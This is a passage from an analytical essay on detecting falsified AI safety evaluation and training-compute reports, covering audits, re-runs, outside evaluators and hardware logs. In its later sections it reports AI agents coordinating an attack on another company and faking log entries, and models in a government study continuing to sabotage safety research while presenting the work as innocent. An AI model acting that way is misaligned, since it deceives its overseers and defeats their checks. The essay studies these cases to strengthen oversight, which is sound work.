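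This comparison catches altered scores, dropped attempts, tests of an old version and tests with no log. It can also cover every report, so a falsifier faces a 50% chance of being caught even if it exposes only half of the false reports. Re-running the tests for one report in ten gives her at most a 10% chance of being caught, which is below the 14% at which she breaks even.

Recomputing a reported score from the test logs won't reveal problems that arose before logging began. If an evaluator gave the model a poor prompt, the logs will only show the poor results. If her scoring script marks long attempts as failures and the checking program uses the same script, the program will reproduce her wrong score. Someone outside the evaluation team should therefore write the program from the test protocol. Most mismatches in the first few months will probably be innocent, such as a renumbered task,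 so the company should ask staff to explain them before suspecting falsification. Staff will also learn what the program checks, and anyone still determined to lie will manipulate the test's set-up instead.

### Reviewing the set-up and the exclusions

A reviewer who did not run the test can compare its settings with the protocol and with the settings the company uses when it wants a high score. For example, the launch team might advertise a coding result for which the model had ten attempts and a code editor, when the model had only one attempt and no tools in the safety evaluation. The evaluator has to explain such a difference, though there may be a good reason for it.

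The reviewer can check exclusions by calculating the lowest and highest possible scores. If all eight "crashes" were failures, the model solved 54 tasks out of 100, and if all eight were successes, it solved 62. The threshold of 60 lies between these scores, so the exclusions decide the outcome and the reviewer should read all eight transcripts. If the engineer had excluded only two tasks, the range would be 54 to 56 and the reviewer could move on.

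This review catches convenient exclusions and undisclosed departures from the protocol. It is much less likely to catch a prompt that looks sensible but that the model handles badly, because the reviewer would notice only by trying other prompts. It also doesn't reveal why someone chose a weak setting, and a reviewer who shares the engineer's deadline may prefer not to ask.

### Blind re-runs

In a blind re-run, a second team receives the model and the protocol but not the original score or the name of whoever produced it. The second team files its own score before anyone compares the two scores. If it knew the first score was 54, it would have less reason to look for mistakes once it got a similar score.

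Re-runs catch invented tests, tests of the wrong version and large alterations, but they are bad at catching small alterations. A single score has a standard deviation of about five tasks, as noted earlier, so the difference between two honest scores has a standard deviation of about seven. If staff report a score of 54 and a re-run gives 62, the gap therefore proves very little. The log comparison would expose a change of a single task.

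Re-runs become more informative when the company records how each report differs from its re-run and keeps those records for years. Suppose ten of one engineer's reports average eight tasks below the re-runs. The average of ten such differences has a standard deviation of only about two tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause may still be innocent, such as an outdated tool, but an investigator has a reason to ask her about it.

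A second team that follows a weak protocol will get the same weak result, so the company can ask that team for two runs, one that follows the protocol exactly and one with whatever prompts and tools the team thinks best. If the first run scores 55, as reported, and the second scores 75, the original report was probably true, but the committee should not rely on it as a measure of what the model can do.

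An external evaluator can help when everyone inside the company has the same reason to ignore a false report, such as when one executive sets the bonuses of both the staff who write reports and the staff who check them. External evaluators can also catch a system card that contradicts the internal reports behind it. But they usually know less about the model than the people who trained it, and they will miss whatever the company doesn't show them.

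### Ten false reports among two hundred

Re-runs are too expensive for every report, so the company has to choose. Suppose its staff file 200 reports in a year, ten of them false, and it re-runs 20 at random. For simplicity, assume that a re-run always exposes a false report. The chance that all ten escape selection is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34,

so the company has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. Each false report, however, has only a 10% chance of selection. The company will probably learn that it has a problem, while each falsifier will probably get away with it. A board that hears only the first figure may think that its checks deter people when they do not. Doubling the re-runs to 40 raises the two figures to about 90% and 20%.

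The company can catch more false reports with 20 re-runs if it concentrates on risky reports. Suppose 40 reports are risky because the score is close to a threshold, the launch is near or the author excluded many attempts, and suppose eight of the ten false reports are among them. The company re-runs 16 of the risky reports and four of the other 160.

| | 20 re-runs at random | 16 risky reports and 4 others |
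|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection for a false report | 10% | 40% if risky, 2.5% if not |
| False reports it can expect to find | 1 | 3.25 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 66% | 99% |

These gains depend on staff not knowing the rule. Suppose the company counts scores between 55 and 64 as risky, and the engineer with 62 finds out. If she reports 59, she faces a 40% chance of a re-run, and with $100,000 to gain and $600,000 to lose, she expects to lose $180,000. If she reports 54 instead, she has to hide eight tasks rather than three, which makes the lie easier to find if anyone looks, but the chance of a re-run falls to 2.5% and she expects to gain $82,500.

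A falsifier gains even more if she can see the list of re-runs before she files. She can then report honestly when her name is on it and lie when it isn't, and the company will get 20 clean results. The draw should therefore happen after staff have signed their reports.

The company can also keep the chance of a re-run for ordinary reports high enough that staff don't gain by lying. With 40 re-runs, it could select 24 of the 160 ordinary reports, or 15%, and 16 of the 40 risky ones. The engineer who moves her score to 54 would then expect to lose $5,000, which is only just enough to deter her. This doubles the cost to $800,000 a year. Whatever weights the company uses, it should treat a score just above a threshold the same as one just below it, to avoid the bias in New York's re-marking of exams.

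### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A developer usually chooses the outsiders who test its models, and sometimes pays them. The best evidence on how this affects honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report them to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

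The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers changed the rules in four ways for about half of the factories, chosen at random.

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
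- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks on a sample of these factories so they could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. They did not use the results of these back-checks to pay or penalise anyone.

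Under the old rules, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for suspended particulates, a common air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59% were over it. About 73% of the reported particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

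Many auditors probably hadn't measured anything. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant. An evaluator whose budget doesn't cover the test has to leave some of the work undone, even if nobody asks for a false result.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and were more truthful where the new rules applied, so incentives explain the change better than differences in honesty between firms. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of the new reports still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

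The factories cut pollution in response to the better reports. Six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treated group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to improve. Part of the difference in averages also comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

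The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Their reasoning for combining the changes is still persuasive. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency, and without back-checks a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

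The experiment applies more to an AI developer's outside evaluators than to its engineers, who are employees and can't pick their clients. The regulator in the experiment also acted on what it learned, and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories in the year before. So a developer that improves its reports but launches models regardless of what they show should not expect safer models. Back-checks should work at least as well on software as on factories, because emissions change from week to week, whereas a second team can test exactly the same version of a model.

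### Six days at OpenAI

No AI developer is known to assign its evaluators at random or pay them from a common fund. The most detailed public account of what outsiders can see comes from an investigation of AI behaviour rather than staff reports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

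OpenAI offered the team two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine members of staff. They could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which the company had locked away. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards or its plans to prevent another attack.

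The selection of transcripts matters because, as the researchers reported, the first set had gaps. OpenAI had picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the researchers' third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search. The researchers then took a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

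An evaluator could use the same method on staff reports, for example by drawing jobs at random from a computing cluster's records and asking to see the report on each. This would catch an employee who hid a log but forgot to remove the job from the cluster's records, but not one who could remove both. At OpenAI, both sets of records came from the company.

The logs were not fully reliable either, because agents had faked entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. Every case the team found was small and easy to spot. Log comparison depends on accurate logs, so neither the engineer nor the model under test can have access to the system that writes them.

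OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the team's private version had more than 100. The researchers say that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Gujarat's auditors faced a much more direct form of this pressure, since a factory could replace an auditor who told the truth.

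The team did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication and had no mandate to check it. If an employee had falsified part of that report, the team could have discovered it only by accident.

### Evaluators inside the company

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months and, in Anthropic's version, have access comparable to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that at the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

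The parties soon disagreed over who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but it kept a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole texts.

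Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. In October, Anthropic also gave a METR team of six employee-level access. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. That is a fair objection to the claim that the team could check everything, but the sampling example shows that a small team can still deter falsification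 if it chooses what to check unpredictably and staff know it can open any file.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, while Transluce's initial engagement lasts six weeks. METR will study a single large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

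Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they talk to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have much less access than an employee, since they can't read the company's internal messages. He adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was still the case in late November.

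This last gap is the most serious one for deterring false reports. Transluce comes closest to filling it, because it will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. But nobody has the job of picking internal reports at random and comparing them with the logs. The job would take perhaps two people and less access than the assessors have asked for.

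Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, also limit what Apollo can publish from what employees tell it. If a tester told Apollo that her lead had changed a score, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects people from untested accusations, but it makes access to the logs essential, because without them Apollo would have little besides the tester's word. The tester may also decide not to talk, given that OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees. Two of them blamed their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

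### Publishing the logs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, goes much further in its plan for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. It proposes that nearly all frontier research take place in monitored data centres whose records anyone can examine. Code, prompts, experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into a database inside each centre, and anything a member of the public asked to see would become public. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret. To stop anyone smuggling them out, each centre would send out only about one megabyte per second.

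The group mainly wants to improve public decisions about AI, but part of its argument also applies to falsification. A company can learn how a small team of auditors works, what it has time for and which files it tends to open, but it can't predict what thousands of strangers will look for. If each of 50 outsiders independently had a 5% chance of noticing a false result, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them would. The falsifier could also be caught by someone who reads the log five years later with better tools. In practice the outsiders would not be independent, because they would focus on the same famous models, and a dull test log might get no readers.

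Publication weakens security. The group guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects elsewhere under full publication, 47% if auditors inside a secure site published edited reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors could not leave the site. It still prefers publication because it is more afraid of bad regulation than of secret projects, though people who know more about espionage may well disagree. Publishing safety logs carries further risks. A transcript of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack, and developers could train future models on published test questions, which would spoil the test.

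Publication could also lead companies to run fewer tests. The group concedes that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad, because they couldn't hide the results. If only one developer published its logs, it would also give its methods to rivals and get nothing in return. It could get some of the benefit of publication by letting outside analysts search the full logs on its premises. It would change the analysts often and not tell staff who was coming or what they wanted to see. The analysts would publish their conclusions but take no code with them.

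### Reports that AI systems write or grade

An engineer reporting test results may not have read the transcripts of her own tests. Developers increasingly use AI models for research tasks, and a model can grade thousands of attempts and draft the report in less time than she needs to read ten. Using a model removes some of the human temptations to falsify results, such as a bonus, but the results are only as reliable as the model.

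In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested whether four Anthropic models would undermine safety research if a developer used them for it. None did so on its own initiative. When the institute gave them work in which an earlier model had already begun undermining the research, three of the four continued in 3% to 7% of cases. One of the three often presented the work as innocent while its private reasoning showed otherwise. The institute urges caution about all these results because it covered a limited range of situations and the models could tell its tests from ordinary use when asked.

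Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate problem. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of their material, and the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two data sets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which made deceptive acts sound harmless. The analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. When UK AISI staff checked their grader's reports of spontaneous sabotage by hand, they concluded that the reports were errors.

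If three of 100 tasks are wrongly marked as failed, a score of 62 solved tasks becomes 59. A person should read every attempt that could move a score across a threshold, and a random sample of the rest. Having a second model from a different developer grade the attempts can help find disagreements, though the models may make the same mistakes. The company should also keep the grading instructions, since telling a model to "be strict about partial solutions" is an easy way to lower a score without altering the numbers directly.

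Whoever signs the report remains responsible for it, and having a model write it should be no more of an excuse than having a human assistant write it. An engineer who trusts an AI grader that has always worked well makes an honest error if it fails. She is reckless if she forwards its summary without checking it, knowing that the grader often miscounts.

### Missing logs, missing tests and judgement calls

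Every check described so far depends on having evidence to examine. The computing cluster's job list may reveal runs that an engineer left out of the log, but if a test is small enough to run on a laptop, the company will probably find out about the omission only if a colleague reports it.

Tests that nobody ran are even harder to check. A company can keep a list of planned tests and require a report on each, so that a skipped test shows up as a missing report. This doesn't help if the person who wrote the list left out the test most likely to reveal a problem. That person hasn't falsified anything, because nobody promised the test and no report makes a misleading claim about it. An outside evaluator can ask why the test is missing, but only if the company lets evaluators choose their own questions.

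The hardest cases depend on judgement. Two honest evaluators might read a transcript in which a model deletes a file it was told to keep, and one might call this a mistake while the other calls it deception. No log or re-run can settle which is right, and the field has few agreed standards for such cases. In 2025, UK AISI criticised studies of whether models scheme against their developers, saying that many relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting.

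This uncertainty means a dishonest evaluator can always choose the milder reading and defend it. The company can have two people classify each doubtful transcript without seeing each other's answers, and report how often they disagree. If one evaluator's readings are milder than her partners' in 30 of 35 cases, someone should ask her why. She may be right more often than they are, and only a careful reading of the 35 transcripts could show it.

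## Checking compute reports

A checker can measure how many chips a training run occupies, for how many days, and how much electricity it uses. A company trains only a few large models a year, so it can check every compute report rather than a sample. Regulators do much less checking. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, an account of an experiment on measuring compute, points out that the legal thresholds now rely on developers' own reports.

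### Two ways to calculate training compute

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The first starts from the model's design. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) on every piece of text,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Many models are not dense and use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should be the number used on each token, which is easier to misstate than the total.

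The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips have to wait for data and for one another. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), developers commonly achieve around 50% in training.

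Suppose a company trains a dense model with 3 × 10¹¹ parameters on 6 × 10¹³ tokens. The first formula gives 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations. The company uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run takes 5.4 million seconds, or about 62 days.

The *Issue Brief* on measuring compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, considers the first method more precise but accepts both. Its version of the second method multiplies chip-days by peak speed, without adjusting for utilisation. In this example that gives 2.7 × 10²⁶, which is far too high as an estimate but useful as a ceiling. If a run stays below a legal threshold even at 100% utilisation, there is no need to settle the exact figure.

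### A report that is ten days short

Suppose the head of the training team reports 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations because he wants to stay below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take 52 days. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, recorded 62 days, so he has to explain the extra ten days.

A staff member whose compute report is questioned can say that utilisation was 33%. That would make the numbers agree, and it is plausible because many honest teams do no better. He could also say that the cluster lost ten days to hardware failures. The scheduler log is enough to justify questioning the report, but not to determine whether it is false.

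His report also has to fit the first formula. He can't easily misstate the number of parameters, since anyone with the finished model can count them, so he has to claim 50 trillion training tokens instead of 60 trillion. A company that requires both calculations in every report forces a falsifier to make two consistent false claims that depend on different records.

### Records that would settle the matter

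The most useful records are probably the checkpoints, the copies of the model that training software saves at regular intervals, usually with a step number. If each step covers 60 million tokens, a final checkpoint at step 1,000,000 means the model trained on 60 trillion tokens. If it had trained on 50 trillion, as he claims, training would have stopped near step 833,000. The time between checkpoints also shows the training speed, which is about 11.1 million tokens per second at 40% utilisation and 9.3 million at 33%. To hide the true figures, he would have to alter the step numbers and times in hundreds of files, and another team may run the storage system that recorded when each file arrived.

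If the times look doubtful, a colleague can load a checkpoint, resume training on the same cluster for an hour and measure the speed. This takes 50,000 chip-hours, which cost $100,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, or 1/1,500 of the cost of the full run.

A profiler measures what the chips are doing, but its reading is more ambiguous. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again later. The profiler's figure includes these repeated operations, but neither the Forum nor the Commission counts them. If the profiler shows 40%, the team head can say that a sixth of the operations were repeats and that the true figure is 33%. The checker then has to look at the training settings, which show how much the software recomputed.

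Cloud bills show chip-hours, and the team head can't edit the supplier's invoice. The supplier would have charged for 75 million chip-hours in this case, while a 52-day run would have used 62.5 million, a difference worth $25 million at the same price. If he had shortened the run in the scheduler log, the bill would reveal it. The bill would not contradict a claim of low utilisation, because the supplier charges the same for an idle chip as for a busy one.

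Power readings might distinguish the two, but the evidence so far is from a very small test. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes 88 simulated training workloads on two older Nvidia chips. Its best method estimated the number of operations with a median error of 10.4%, and a simpler method that used only power had a median error of 12.9%. When the experimenter designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The false report here is 17% below the true figure, a gap smaller than that median error. Such readings could strengthen a suspicion, but a company should not dismiss anyone based on them.

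A report can also be checked against a statement made before the run. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers share the expected compute and the start and end dates in advance. If the team head had planned for 60 trillion tokens and 62 days, he would have to explain why the run took as long as planned but covered a sixth less text. Plans change, so the difference alone would not prove that the report was false.

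All these checks can miss compute that staff have labelled as something else. In an earlier example, an employee recorded a second training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations as "research experiments". That run would take nearly 12 days on this cluster, yet every figure in the report on the main run would be true. The checker should therefore start from the finished model and trace it backwards, using the record of which checkpoints each job loaded and saved. If the "research" job started from the main run's last checkpoint and produced the released model, it was part of the training.

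### False numbers and permissive counting rules

Two honest people can report very different compute totals if they count different things. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the long first stage on a large body of text, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for other methods, including using an AI model to generate synthetic training data, and distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher".

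*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper et al., 2025) proposes the strictest of three sets of rules. Its first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, although it allows practical approximations. The table applies each set to an invented project.

| Activity | Compute (10²⁶ operations) | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
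| Main run | 0.90 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning before release | 0.03 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, mostly discarded | 0.12 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| A version of the model that the team abandoned | 0.15 | Leaves out | Normally leaves out | Counts |
| Teacher model trained for the project | 2.00 | Not mentioned | Leaves out | Counts |
| Total | | 0.93 | 1.05 | 3.20 |

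The Forum's total assumes that a developer leaves out whatever the brief doesn't mention. On that assumption, the student model's total is below 10²⁶, but under the Commission's rules it is just above.

The Forum leaves out abandoned versions because the final model does not explicitly include anything from them. It also treats separately trained models, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, as separate even if they work together in one product. When several variants of a model pass a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each period, for example every six months.

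As a general rule, the Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it publishes the samples, it can leave that compute out. It can also leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments in generating data, and training reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

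The largest gap in the Commission's rules concerns teacher models. A company has to count the compute a teacher uses to generate private data for a student model, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. Under SB 53, the teacher in the table would still cross California's threshold by itself, but this would not affect a developer that distils from another company's teacher.

How later fine-tuning is counted depends on who does it. SB 53 adds the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning to the original total. In the EU, a different company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. For a model trained with 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is 3.6 × 10²⁵. The threshold is only an indicative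 criterion, but it gives a company slightly above it a reason to underreport its compute.

The Forum's and the Commission's rules also allow different amounts of error. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, so a developer with a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ could report 0.99 × 10²⁶ without breaking its rules. The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate within 30%, and 1.08 × 10²⁶ is within 30% of 0.9 × 10²⁶. The team head is still at fault, because the Commission asks for the provider's "best judgement" and he knows that his figure is wrong. But the wide margin makes his lie harder to prove, since he can call the figure an estimate. A company should require him to record his assumptions and to treat the model as having crossed the threshold if the margin of error includes it.

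Rules that let developers leave out some compute have some justification. Recomputation doesn't make a model more capable, and counting safety tests would give a company near a threshold a reason to run fewer of them. Synthetic data is also hard to track when several projects share it. A developer can avoid much of the argument over which rule to use by naming the rule it followed and listing the compute for every activity, including those it left out of the total. Readers who prefer another rule can then recalculate the total. Openly choosing the Forum's rule is not falsification, unlike knowingly listing part of the released model's training as an abandoned experiment.

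### Signed hardware logs and replayed training

Someone who controls the cluster's software can alter every record on it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains an early proposal for logs that even the owner of the chips would find hard to fake. The chips would run special firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. At random moments, the firmware would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of that copy. The chip could sign the hash with a secret key and send it to an inspector's server, or store it where only the firmware can write.

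The developer would keep a record of each run, with its data, settings and checkpoints, and would have to show that the recorded training produces the snapshots on the chips. An inspector can test the record without repeating the whole run. She picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint. The two will rarely match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. With 1,000 checkpoints, five replays use about 0.5% of the original compute.

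In the example, the chips would hold snapshots from the ten days of training that the report leaves out. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 65% of the chips would have at least one from that period. An inspector who examined three of the 50,000 chips at random would have a 96% chance of finding such a snapshot. The team head could not produce a record that stopped at 50 trillion tokens and also led to that snapshot.

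Hidden runs are harder to find because the inspector doesn't know which chips to examine. For an owner with 100,000 chips and a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. That figure applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, so the method suits large violations better than a run 8% over the limit.

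Much of this system did not exist when Shavit proposed it. Developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The firmware would have to find the model in the chip's memory and distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no simple solution to the second problem. An owner with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would look for signs of tampering.

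Random replays can also miss a falsified record. Suppose the team head removes a sixth of the checkpoints from the middle of the record and renumbers the rest. Only the segment joining the two halves is false, and replaying five of the roughly 830 segments at random has a 0.6% chance of including it. Testing every segment for an abrupt change in the model's parameters takes little compute and should find the join. Baker and colleagues list many such tests but warn that researchers have done few experiments on them and that someone may invent new attacks. For example, a developer could submit "training" code that copies in parameters calculated elsewhere.

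### Six layers and how ready they are

In a working paper for the research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues examine how countries could verify an agreement on AI. The paper has not had formal peer review. The researchers assume a state may be determined to cheat, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that an error in one need not undermine the others.

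The first layer uses security features inside the chips, which could sign a certificate for every job. Some versions already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But these features have a poor security record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. If the chips are insecure, millions of them might need to be replaced.

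The second layer is a device that copies a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the device can keep only a fraction of the data. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

The third layer measures power and other physical signals from outside the chips and compares them with the declared work. In one version, the inspector counts chip-hours and assumes that the developer used them efficiently. If she assumes 40% utilisation in the example, a false report of 0.9 × 10²⁶ accounts for only 62.5 million of the 75 million chip-hours, and the unexplained 12.5 million reveal the under-reporting. If she cautiously assumes 50%, an honest report of 1.08 × 10²⁶ accounts for only 60 million, so the developer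 wrongly appears to have under-reported. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what utilisation the developer could realistically achieve and helping it to reach that level. Even then, this layer could miss a fairly small amount of undeclared compute.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. They depend on people and are the closest to ready because they need no new hardware. Their effect is uncertain, since a company or state can limit who knows about a violation and choose loyal people to carry it out. According to the paper, a determined cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

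### One dishonest employee or a whole company

A company needs very little of this to catch one dishonest employee. A team head can write a false report and perhaps alter his own logs, but he doesn't control the scheduler, the storage system, the supplier's invoices and the finished model all at once.

| Check | One dishonest employee | Employee and cluster administrators together | Whole company | Ready now? |
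|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare both formulas with the scheduler log | Exposes most crude lies | They can alter the log | It can alter the log | Yes |
| Trace checkpoints and time a short re-run | Should settle most cases | They may be able to forge the files | It can supply forged files | Yes |
| Compare with bills or meter readings from outside suppliers | Exposes hidden chip time | Exposes hidden chip time | Exposes it at known sites if the supplier is honest | Yes |
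| Replay parts of the training | Rarely needed | Useful | Useful, but some attacks have no proven defence | Partly |
| Signed chip logs, network taps and power sensors | Not needed | Rarely needed | Needed for strong assurance | No |

The second column of results is a reason to divide the work. If the people who keep the scheduler log report to the head of training, he can ask them to falsify it. The company can make this harder by having its finance department get the bills directly from the supplier, and by hashing the scheduler log every night, as with the evaluation log.

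Collusion by the whole company is a more serious risk for compute than for many test scores. A company avoids legal duties when a model stays below 10²⁶ operations, while an individual engineer may gain little. The temptation to underreport is greatest for a company about to cross that threshold for the first time, because the law already applies to a company that has trained a model above it. If the company's managers don't want an accurate total, a check they control won't produce one.

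A regulator that suspects a compute report is false can already ask cloud suppliers for the developer's chip-hours and electricity companies for its meter readings. If the developer owns its data centres, the readings are less precise because they include cooling and other equipment. The regulator also can't request readings for a data centre it doesn't know exists. Shavit proposed finding such data centres by tracking specialised chips from the factory onwards, which is possible because only a few companies make the chips. An employer checking its own staff would have no use for this tracking.

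## Protecting and rewarding staff who report falsification

An employee who falsifies a report without altering any record can pass every check on logs and compute totals. Suppose the engineer who runs the hacking evaluation tells a colleague beforehand to give the model one attempt and no code editor, because otherwise it will score above 60. The model solves 48 tasks. The colleague can report that she weakened the test on purpose, which neither the log nor a re-run can show.

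Colleagues may also know which planned tests nobody ran, or why someone filed a training run under "research experiments". Expecting one of them to report her deters the engineer in the same way as an audit. Suppose four colleagues know what she did, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, which is more than twice the 14% at which she breaks even.

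In practice the four colleagues may not decide independently. Each may leave the reporting to the others, and all four may be afraid of the same manager. If they would either all report or all stay silent, the chance of a report falls back to 10%. The engineer can also tell fewer people, but then she has nobody to alter the scheduler log or approve her report without proper review.

### What a report costs the person who makes it

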